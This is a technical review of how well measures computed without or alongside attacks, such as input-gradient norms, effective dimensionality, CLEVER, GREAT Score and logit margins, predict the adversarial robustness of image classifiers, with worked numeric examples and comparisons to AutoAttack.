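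The linear classifier from the section on curvature shows how strong the second effect can be. Its input gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class. If ‖w‖ is 1 and the correct class's logit is higher by 2, then p is 0.881 and the gradient has length 0.119. Multiplying the logits by 5 reduces that length to 0.0002 and raises the probability margin from 0.76 to 0.9999, but leaves every adversarial example unchanged. Both measures therefore fail the rescaling check.

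### Published models and a stronger attack

Kim and colleagues also applied their measures to more than 100 models from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This set is more varied, since it includes vision transformers and models trained on images generated by diffusion models, but 29 of the 63 available CIFAR-10 models had one of the two WideResNet architectures from the main study.

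Five measures correlated clearly with the gap on all three datasets: the input-gradient norm, and the average loss and probability margin on both clean and PGD examples. The path norm's correlation was much weaker than among the robust networks in the main study, with a total τ of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among models with the same architecture, τ rose to 0.24 and 0.55, though the CIFAR-10 figure varied widely between architectures. The differences might come from activation functions or training data, but RobustBench doesn't record enough about training to check.

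This is encouraging evidence that the input-gradient norm predicts the gap. The check covered only the gap, so it doesn't show whether the norm can rank published models by robust accuracy, which matters to someone choosing a model from RobustBench.

Running AutoAttack on all the networks in the main study would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. The team instead calculated the gap with both PGD and AutoAttack for 30 of the RobustBench models, and all but two of the results lay almost on a straight line. For models like these, the correlations with the gap would probably hold under AutoAttack. But the 30 models come from a leaderboard that already uses AutoAttack, whereas the 1,344 networks include hundreds with single-step training, for which ten-step PGD may be more likely to overestimate robustness.

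The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Its 1,344 networks are all residual networks trained on one dataset of small images, and all the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm. The collection also gives equal weight to every combination of options, including some that few people would choose, such as single-step training without augmentation. Each total τ depends on this mixture and would have been different in a collection with fewer fragile networks.

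### Later work and the problem with averages

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a similar scale with AutoAttack or more varied architectures. Sharpness measures mostly did poorly in this adversarial setting, although they did best in the comparison of ordinary generalization by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also trained their networks until the loss reached a set threshold, which the adversarial comparison did not do. This removed most differences in how well their networks fitted the training data, and such differences have a large influence on the adversarial results.

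*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises the use of averages. It tested 24 measures, also on ordinary generalization, and evaluated each by its performance in its worst settings instead of on average. No measure predicted generalization reliably across all the CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) settings, and averages had hidden some of the failures. The criticism applies to ψ and π too. An average τ of 0.4 could come from a measure that is moderately useful everywhere, or from one that works very well in most settings and ranks networks backwards in the rest.

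*Position* (2025) proposes testing measures for fragility. Modest changes to a network's size, optimizer or stopping point usually have little effect on its ordinary test performance, so a good measure should also change little. This test needs adjusting for adversarial robustness, which can change a great deal with the stopping point. A good measure of robustness would change with early stopping about as strongly as robust accuracy does, and stay about the same under changes that don't affect robust accuracy.

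Xu and Zhang question whether any measure of a finished network can explain robust overfitting. An earlier version of their work proposed one, the Weight-Curvature Index:

WCI = Σₖ √(‖Wₖ‖² · Tr(Hₖ))

Here Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k, and Tr(Hₖ) is the trace of that layer's Hessian. Each term is the square root of the product used in relative sharpness. During adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index rose and fell with the robust generalization gap. This shows that the index can track the gap in a single network during training, but not that it can rank different networks.

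They also used the index to adjust the learning rate during training. The network's final robust accuracy was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% under a standard schedule. Peak robust accuracy was much closer, at 53.80% and 53.04%, so the main benefit was to keep robust accuracy from falling late in training.

The revised version no longer mentions the index in its title or abstract. Xu and Zhang now argue that robust overfitting depends on how curvature and the randomness of the training updates change over time. When the learning rate drops, robust accuracy first jumps on both training and test images. The loss curvature then keeps growing, and robust accuracy on test images declines. Someone choosing between downloaded models usually has only the final weights, so a predictor that relied on the training history would be of little use to them.

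## Does effective dimensionality predict robustness better than parameter count?

Unlike parameter count, effective dimensionality depends on training, so it can distinguish between two networks of the same size. Khachaturov and Mullins found that networks with lower effective dimensionality tended to be more robust. But they provide little evidence for comparisons between architectures, and rescaling the loss or the weights can change a network's effective dimensionality without changing any of its predictions.

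### Counting the weights that the data determine

A network usually has far more weights than its training data can pin down. Effective dimensionality estimates how many directions in weight space the data have determined:

N = Σ λ/(λ + z)

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, and z is a positive constant. A direction with λ far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with λ far below z adds almost 0. Take an invented network with four weights and z = 1:

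| Eigenvalue | Contribution | Eigenvalue divided by 10 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | **2.49** | | **1.51** |

The parameter count is 4 in both cases, but effective dimensionality falls from 2.49 to 1.51.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* applied it to small neural networks in the early 1990s and credited the idea to Gull. A Bayesian starts with a range of plausible values for each weight, and the data narrow that range. If the variance along some direction is 1/z before seeing the data and 1/(λ + z) afterward, the data have reduced it by a fraction λ/(λ + z). In MacKay's version, z is the strength of the penalty on large weights during training, so it isn't arbitrary.

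In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) applied effective dimensionality to modern networks. They trained a 2,181-parameter classifier on points in a plane, then moved its weights. Moving them a distance of 10, about half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions left every predicted label unchanged. Moving them 0.1 along the three most curved directions shifted the decision boundary substantially.

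They also used effective dimensionality to predict ordinary generalization. Among ResNet-18 networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-100, all with a low training loss, its correlation with test loss was 0.94. Wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality, and they did better on new data. The logarithm of the path norm had the same correlation with test loss. One flatness measure had a correlation of −0.84, meaning that the networks that did better on new data tended to be sharper by that measure.

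*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines effective dimension differently, through the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to its parameters. For large models with enough data, and under a condition on the Fisher information matrix, this quantity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it would add little information beyond the parameter count.

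### Why a simpler model might be more robust

Khachaturov and Mullins started from the intuition that robustness depends on a model's complexity. They wanted a measure of complexity that reflects both the architecture and the data, whereas parameter count depends only on the architecture.

The intuition is incomplete because effective dimensionality describes sensitivity to changes in the weights, while an attacker changes the input. Even a linear classifier, which is about as simple as a model can be, can have a decision boundary very close to an image. The relationship between complexity and robustness also depends on how complexity is measured. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, 2022) measured complexity by the number of linear segments in the decision boundary and found that robust models were more complex than non-robust ones.

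### Tests on widely used image classifiers

Khachaturov and Mullins tested about a dozen ImageNet models from three families: ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and the classification versions of YOLOv8. They also tested 19 models each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from the ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG families. They attacked the models with PGD and AutoAttack at perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, and tested them with random Gaussian noise.

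They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. If model A has 90% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, while model B has 70% and 42%, their ratios are 0.50 and 0.60. B therefore ranks higher, although it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. The ratio helps to separate robustness from clean accuracy, but someone choosing a model usually needs the accuracy under attack itself.

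Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones from the same family, though sometimes only marginally and not in every family. Across families, size had little correlation with robustness. Effective dimensionality was a better predictor there, as models with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust to PGD, AutoAttack and noise.

It is hard to tell how much better effective dimensionality predicts robustness than parameter count, because the comparison rests on scatter plots without a correlation coefficient for either measure. In most model families, effective dimensionality fell steadily as models grew, so the two measures rank the models within such a family in the same order, and neither can predict robustness better there. Only comparisons between families can show an advantage, and those involve just three families on ImageNet and five on CIFAR.

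The ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR were the main exceptions to the trend between effective dimensionality and robustness. Effective dimensionality also had no clear relationship with model size in these two families. Under PGD, VGG networks with higher effective dimensionality were sometimes more robust. The ResNet exception matters because residual networks dominate research on robustness.

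The AutoAttack results also use an unusually lenient standard, top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest scores. If an attack moves the right class from first place to second, the image is an adversarial example by the usual definition, but top-5 accuracy still counts the answer as correct. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, random guessing would score 50%.

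### Tests on adversarially trained networks

The clearest results come from a separate experiment with a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets. Khachaturov and Mullins compared ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, with and without AWP and extra training data. Ordinary training without additions nearly always gave the highest effective dimensionality. These are the average reductions relative to the baseline:

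| Network | With AWP | With AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WideResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

They fitted a straight line relating effective dimensionality to relative performance under attack. The lowest R² among the three architectures was 0.73. A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality went with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative performance. For a network with 85% clean accuracy, raising relative performance from 50% to 55.5% would raise robust accuracy from 42.5% to 47.2%.

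Parameter count explains none of this variation, because every network of a given architecture has the same number of parameters. Any measure related to training would explain more of it.

Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, which they describe as mainly poorly pre-trained models, before plotting the results, but they don't report how many. The training options they list allow only about 12 combinations per architecture, so removing a few models could change the fit's R² considerably. A developer trying to predict robustness also can't discard outliers, because identifying them requires already knowing how robust each network is.

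A high R² can also come from the easy distinction between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. These four networks are invented:

| Network | Effective dimensionality | Relative performance under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0% |
| Robust A | 60 | 55% |
| Robust B | 65 | 60% |
| Robust C | 70 | 65% |

A straight line fitted to all four networks has an R² of 0.81 and slopes in the expected direction. But effective dimensionality ranks the three robust networks in exactly the reverse order of their robustness. If the published fits include ordinarily trained networks, an R² of 0.73 doesn't show that effective dimensionality can rank robust networks.

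AWP complicates the result further. Xu and Zhang found that it narrows the robust generalization gap by suppressing the directions in which the loss curves most. Smaller eigenvalues reduce effective dimensionality, so AWP would tend to lower it even if the measure had no other connection to robustness.

Lower confidence alone does not explain why adversarial training lowered effective dimensionality, which favours the measure. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, which tends to make their loss surfaces sharper, as Walter and colleagues found for a ResNet-18. On its own, this should have raised effective dimensionality. The loss surface can be sharper while effective dimensionality is lower if the adversarially trained network concentrates its curvature in fewer directions.

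Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that they tested no very large models, and they leave vision transformers to future work. They also acknowledge that their results don't establish a causal link between effective dimensionality and robustness. A causal test would have to change effective dimensionality while keeping the rest of the training method the same.

### The same eigenvalues as flatness

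Effective dimensionality uses the same Hessian eigenvalues as the common flatness measures. If every eigenvalue is far below z, each term is about λ/z, so N is about the trace divided by z. If every eigenvalue is far above or far below z, N is about the number of eigenvalues above z.

The choice of z can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose network A has one nonzero eigenvalue, 100, and network B has two, both 10. With z = 1, A scores 0.99 and B scores 1.82. With z = 1,000, A scores 0.091 and B scores 0.020. Khachaturov and Mullins do not state which value they used.

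Rescaling the loss has a similar effect. In the opening example, dividing the loss by ten lowered N from 2.49 to 1.51. Summing the loss over 10,000 test images instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by 10,000, which would raise N in that example to almost 4. Researchers can avoid this by using one convention for all models. The effect of confidence is harder to avoid, because scaling up the logits enough would lower N without affecting any adversarial example.

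Rescaling the weights also changes effective dimensionality, though less than it changes the trace. In the earlier two-weight ReLU network, rescaling raised the largest eigenvalue about 50-fold. With z = 1, N rises only from 0.67 to 0.99, because no eigenvalue can add more than 1 to it. Maddox and colleagues recognised this problem and compared only models with the same parameterization. They also relied on the measure only among networks with low training loss. A comparison of ResNet with YOLOv8 goes beyond those limits.

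Khachaturov and Mullins also departed from Maddox and colleagues by computing the Hessian on test data instead of training data. Its eigenvalues therefore depend partly on how confidently the network classifies new images, which is closely related to its clean accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy doesn't necessarily remove that connection.

### How much computation the measure takes

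Computing the whole Hessian is impossible for most networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries. Maddox and colleagues instead used the Lanczos method, which estimates the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without storing the matrix. For their ResNet-18 networks, they used 100 eigenvalues and left out the rest, most of which are close to zero. This caps the estimated effective dimensionality at 100, so it can't distinguish networks that have many more than 100 large eigenvalues.

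Finding 100 eigenvalues takes at least 100 of these multiplications, and each requires roughly as much computation as two gradients. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that comes to about 2 million gradient computations. This is about 20 times the 100,000 that ten-step PGD takes, but less than a fifth of what AutoAttack needs for a model with 60% robust accuracy. Using fewer images would reduce the computation but make the estimate noisier.

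### Dimensions in the space of images

No later study appears to have tested the Hessian-based measure on larger or more robust networks. Related work from 2025 and 2026 looks at dimensions in input or feature space instead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies what it calls a perceptual manifold, the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9.

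To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then compute the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and it equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction. For variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.22, and dividing all four variances by ten does not change it. The team also used a second estimate based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours.

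| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

An ordinary network is therefore confident about images spread across nearly all 3,072 dimensions, and most of those images look like noise. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher where the dimension was lower, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. This is better evidence than the Hessian experiments because it uses the standard test and covers many published defences.

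Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to show why dimension could matter. If a class occupies a d-dimensional shape in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random image to that shape is at least about (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, this lower bound is about 2 when d = 3,060 and about 470 when d = 250.

However, attacks can succeed at much shorter distances. For the lowest-dimensional manifolds, the measured squared distance was about 600, which is a distance of about 24. Perturbations within 8/255 have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, yet they fool even the most robust networks on about 20% of test images. An attacker only needs to make a wrong class slightly more probable than the right one, not raise its probability to 0.9.

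A threshold of 0.9 is also much harder for robust networks to reach, because they give the correct class a probability of only 60–70% on typical test images, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. This could account for part of the difference in dimension. Multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 would let more images pass the threshold without changing any adversarial example.

Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because if one image exceeds the threshold, so do all sufficiently similar images. The estimates describe how unevenly the samples spread out, which depends on the search that finds them. They can also vary greatly between classes within a network. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog value is nearly as high as an ordinary network's.

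This measure also depends on an attack, since its search works much like PGD. A participation ratio can't exceed the number of samples, so measuring a value of 3,060 directly takes more than 3,060 searches per class. An alternative to gradient-based attacks would be most useful for models with gradient masking, but Salvatore and colleagues left those models out because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

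Other studies use intrinsic dimension for different purposes. *GradID* (2025) uses it to detect adversarial inputs, and cites a theoretical result by Amsaleg and colleagues that an input's safety margin shrinks as the dimension of the data around it grows. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the dimension of a network's layers to explain why adversarial training affects vision and language models differently, and then to choose which layer to train against attacks.

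Input dimension also matters. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images get larger, across a range of datasets and architectures. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the way neural networks are built. Input dimension could help explain why robustness differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it can't rank two models that take images of the same size.

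## Can any score computed without attacks rank models by robustness?

Some scores computed without attacks are informative about robustness, but the best-known ones don't rank models reliably across architectures and training methods. CLEVER and GREAT Score aim to estimate how far images are from the decision boundary, a distance that matters more to an attacker than effective dimensionality or flatness. Logit margins can identify the images on which a given model is most vulnerable. Zero-cost proxies score untrained architectures.

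### How CLEVER estimates a safe distance

A local Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a classifier's logits can change near an image. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 2 logits, and nowhere nearby does this lead change by more than 8 per unit of distance. An attacker then has to move the image by at least 2/8, or 0.25, before the rival can win. If the correct class leads a second rival by 3, but that lead can change by 15 per unit, the safe distance drops to 0.2. In general it is

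safe distance = smallest value of (lead over class j) / Lⱼ

over all the wrong classes j, where Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead.

This is a guarantee if every Lⱼ is correct. But Lⱼ is the greatest length that the gradient of the lead reaches anywhere in the region, and checking every point of a region with 3,072 dimensions is impossible. Kim and colleagues used PGD to look for a high value, which brings back the attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated it from random samples instead. Their score, CLEVER, takes six steps for each image:

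1. Pick a wrong class and draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the lead at each point and keep the greatest length.
3. Repeat this until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper limit as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the lead at the image by this estimate, and lower the result to 5 if it is higher.
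6. Do the same for every other wrong class and keep the smallest result.

The fourth step corrects for sampling, since the largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the whole ball. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches can settle into only three families of distributions. The step fits the reverse Weibull family because it has an upper limit, as does the length of the gradient. If the 500 maxima cluster just below 8, for example, the fitted limit might be 8.2.

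CLEVER passes the rescaling check, unlike most of the measures so far. It uses the logits directly, so multiplying them by 100 makes both the lead and its gradient 100 times as large, and their ratio stays the same.

However, computing the score for one image and one wrong class takes 512,000 gradients, about 270 times the 1,900 steps that AutoAttack runs on an image when all its attacks fail. Weng and colleagues therefore used 100 to 500 test images per network.

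### How well CLEVER agrees with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. They compared it with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. These are average Euclidean distances. The CIFAR-10 figures allow any wrong label, while the ImageNet figures are for a randomly chosen one:

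| Network | Distance found by CW | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |

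Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER agrees well with the attacks, but the agreement is mixed when both are used to rank networks. Kendall's τ is 0.67 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.33 for the MNIST ones. For the three ImageNet networks it is −1, because CLEVER reverses the attacks' order. With either the least likely or the second most likely class as the target, τ on ImageNet is 0.33. These groups are tiny and some of the differences are small, so the results offer little evidence that CLEVER ranks networks correctly, though they don't show that it fails.

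CLEVER also isn't a dependable lower bound. For 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, the score exceeded the distance at which CW had already succeeded. For an MNIST network with bounded ReLU, which also caps values from above, the average score for the least likely class was 3.31, but CW needed only 2.35. The gradient through a capped unit is zero, which may explain the overestimate.

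Errors like these are to be expected because, in thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Nearly every random point in a ball of radius 5 around the image is therefore about 5 away from it. CW fooled the CIFAR-10 networks at average distances below 0.3, so the samples provide very little information about the region near the image where the adversarial examples are. A good statistical fit to the sampled maxima can't correct for a steep region that the samples never reach.

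### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that gradient masking undermines CLEVER just as it undermines the attacks CLEVER was meant to replace. Its example takes a fragile network and rounds each input value up to one of 255 evenly spaced levels before the network receives it. This barely changes an ordinary digital image. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

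CLEVER is meant for functions without jumps, and a staircase violates that condition. Goodfellow responded by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then satisfies the condition, but the ramps can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on one.

Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers, so a gradient can become zero even when in theory it shouldn't. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished. He concluded that CLEVER's score is only an estimate of a bound and can't be treated as the bound itself.

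In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), CLEVER's developers reply that it uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. They add that it samples many points, so it can probably escape a small region of masked gradients. They also argue that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network works, who can handle a staircase by computing gradients as if the rounding had left the image unchanged.

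They tested this last remedy on a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. Before the network, they added one of two steps that mask gradients, either reducing colours from 8 bits to 3 or compressing the image as a JPEG. With either step, the CLEVER score fell by between 19% and 28%, so masking the gradients did not inflate it.

The reply deals with the staircase, but Goodfellow had already accepted that users might get reasonable estimates if they knew what was hiding the gradient and removed it. The difficult case is a network whose training has masked the gradients without anyone noticing, and the DenseNet test doesn't cover that. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients, without designing a new attack for each network. Such a measure could at least indicate when to distrust a high CLEVER score.

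The reply also introduced a version of CLEVER that accounts for curvature. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as the target, the original score averaged 0.057 and the new one 0.051, while the CW attack needed a perturbation of 0.310, so adding curvature did not narrow the gap.

### GREAT Score

GREAT Score takes far less computation. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use a generative model to produce images of known classes, run each through the classifier once, and compute

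local score = √(π/2) × (probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class)

A model's GREAT Score is the average of its local scores on 500 generated images. If the classifier gets an image wrong, the local score is zero. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the most likely wrong class 0.05, the local score is about 1.25 × 0.85, or 1.07. Computing the GREAT Score was about 800 to 2,000 times as fast as running AutoAttack on the same images.

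Li and colleagues claim that each local score is a certified distance, within which no perturbation can change the label. Their proof uses the fact that averaging a function over random noise makes it smooth. But the noise in the proof goes into the generator, whereas an attacker changes the finished image, so the smoothness doesn't limit the effect of the attack.

The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) is a counterexample. Its boundary is 0.01 away from the input (1, 1). If we multiply the logits by 100, the predicted class has a probability of 0.993 and the local score is 1.24, which is 124 times the true distance. For the robust models that Li and colleagues tested, the average score stayed below the average distance found by CW, but this isn't guaranteed for other models.

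GREAT Score might still rank models well, and Li and colleagues tested this on 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Its Spearman rank correlation with RobustBench's robust accuracy was 0.66. Spearman's correlation also runs from −1 to 1 but tends to give higher values than Kendall's τ, which is 0.47 for the same figures. When the researchers ran AutoAttack on the generated images, the Spearman correlation with GREAT Score was only 0.37.

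Clean accuracy ranks models about as well as GREAT Score does. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists clean accuracy for nine of the 17 models. On those nine, clean accuracy and GREAT Score both have a τ of 0.61 with robust accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested GREAT Score on five ImageNet models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Clean accuracy correctly orders the four of these models that Ngnawé and colleagues list, while GREAT Score gets two of the six pairs wrong. It isn't surprising that clean accuracy does so well, since GREAT Score's local score is zero for every misclassified image.

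A calibrated version of GREAT Score reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR-10. To calibrate it, Li and colleagues ran the CW attack on the generated images. They then searched for the temperature (a number that divides the values entering the softmax or sigmoid) that best matched the models' scores to the attack results. They also tried four ways of turning logits into values between 0 and 1:

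| Output layer, with the best temperature | Correlation with robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 |

None of these choices changes any model's predicted labels or adversarial examples, yet two of them make the less robust models look more robust. Li and colleagues picked the best of the four on the same 17 models, so the 0.90 doesn't show how well the calibrated score would rank new ones, and the score also depends on attacks.

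Li and colleagues defend the score by noting that AutoAttack's ranking also depends on the perturbation limit and on the images. Its rankings at Euclidean limits of 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.95, and its rankings on the real and the generated images have a correlation of 0.73. They see GREAT Score as a complement to attacks. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it is most useful where an attack would be impractical. They applied it to six commercial face-analysis services that classify gender, and every service scored lower on faces with glasses. They confirmed the difference on one service with Square Attack, which left 65.8% accuracy on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. The score needs a fixed list of classes, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot that answers in free text.

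### Logit margins and vulnerable images

Ngnawé and colleagues try to identify which images a given model could be fooled on, rather than rank models. They use only the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which takes one forward pass to compute. They call a model margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins are always farther from the decision boundary. They prove that the logit margin can perfectly separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every perturbation limit if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

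To see how close real models come to it, they used FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to measure distances to the boundary for 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Within each of 30 of these models, Kendall's τ between logit margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85. Given one vulnerable and one robust image, the logit margin would identify the vulnerable one 93% to 98% of the time. Results were similar for five ImageNet models, with a τ of 0.63 to 0.78. The models include residual networks and transformers with many kinds of adversarial training, a wider range than most proxies have been tested on.

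The two exceptions had a τ of 0.28 and 0.43. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images in either model would also flag about 83% of the robust ones, compared with 12% to 33% in the other models. Both were trained with methods designed to directly push the boundary away from the images. One of them has 63.89% robust accuracy, among the highest in the study, so high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that the margins are informative. Ngnawé and colleagues raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 by training a small extra network to predict the distance, but they trained that network on attack results.

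Logit margins are much less useful for comparing models, because each model has its own scale. 95% of vulnerable images had a margin below 1.20 in one adversarially trained ResNet-18 and below 11.04 in another. A margin of 5 would therefore suggest a robust image in the first network and a vulnerable one in the second. The second network had larger margins but was less robust, at 36.91% against 51.06% for the first.

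Attacking a small number of images can calibrate the logit margin to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, found the logit margin that best separated vulnerable images from robust ones, and used it as a threshold for all 10,000. The resulting robust accuracy estimates were close to the full AutoAttack results, except for the two inconsistent models. Even with 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points in most cases. But the gain over plain sampling is small. If a model's robust accuracy is 50%, an estimate from attacking 300 random images and counting the failures would be off by about 2.3 points on average.

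### Scoring a network before training

Neural architecture search automates the search for good network designs. When the goal is robustness, adversarially training every candidate takes far too much computation. A zero-cost proxy instead scores each design using its random initial weights.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, multiply two quantities and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score should mean a more robust design:

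- The first grows with the similarity between different images' gradients with respect to the weights, which is related to how quickly the network would learn.
- The second is the change in the input gradient over a step in the direction that CURE uses, and it stands for the curvature of the loss.

The score is derived from an upper limit on the loss under attack, but two steps in the derivation are weak. The first quantity should be computed on adversarial examples, but Feng and colleagues use clean images and reverse the sign, partly because they observed that higher values on clean images go with lower robustness. The second quantity requires the gradient to point in the direction of greatest curvature. To support this, they cite a cosine of 0.90 from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but that figure describes a network after adversarial fine-tuning, not one with random weights.

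When used for search, the proxy scored 1,000 random designs in about 25 minutes on one graphics card. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the top-scoring design had a robust accuracy of 49.97% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.59% for the best design from the other search methods. But on Tiny ImageNet, the same design's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 15.72%, compared with 22.74% for a rival design.

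A proxy that finds one successful design may still rank designs poorly in general. Feng and colleagues first tested the proxy's rankings on NAS-Bench-201-R, which records the accuracy of 6,466 ordinarily trained architectures under several attacks. At a perturbation limit of 0.1/255, Kendall's τ between the proxy and accuracy under attack was 0.38 for every attack. At higher limits, it rose to 0.47 for a single gradient step but vanished for Square Attack and for APGD, the stronger version of PGD in AutoAttack.

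Feng and colleagues argue that such tests are uninformative at realistic limits. Without adversarial training, nearly all the networks have robust accuracy close to zero, so there is little difference between them to rank. The high τ for a single gradient step is not evidence of robustness either, because the attack is so weak.

They therefore built Tiny-RobustBench, which contains 223 adversarially trained networks. Their proxy had a τ of about 0.33 on these networks, so it ordered roughly two pairs in three correctly. The best of the earlier proxies they compared reached 0.23. Another earlier proxy, MGM, was designed to predict clean accuracy and had a τ of −0.29. MGM is essentially the first quantity in the new proxy, and reversing its sign would give a τ of 0.29, so the curvature term seems to add little.

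All 223 designs come from one search space and had the same kind of training, so the result provides no evidence about other families. The proxy also gives higher ranks to designs without skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to a later layer. Feng and colleagues recognise this as a mistake, because networks without them are often hard to train. More fundamentally, the initial weights are the same whether the developer then chooses ordinary or adversarial training, so the proxy gives both networks the same score, even if one has a robust accuracy of 0% and the other 50%.

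### Certified methods

Certified methods replace the estimate with a proof, so gradient masking can't distort their results. But Weng and colleagues note that exact verification can take a few hours per image on a network with only a few hundred neurons. At two hours per image, the CIFAR-10 test set would take more than two years. Faster methods prove less robustness than the model has, and Ngnawé and colleagues write that even these are difficult to apply to WideResNets and large transformers.

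Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 the safe distance is 0.32.

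The method has to estimate p from samples, and guaranteeing a large safe distance takes many samples. If every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 copies guarantee a distance of 0.38 at 99.9% confidence, and 10,000 copies guarantee 0.80. Using 10,000 copies for each CIFAR-10 test image takes 100 million forward passes.

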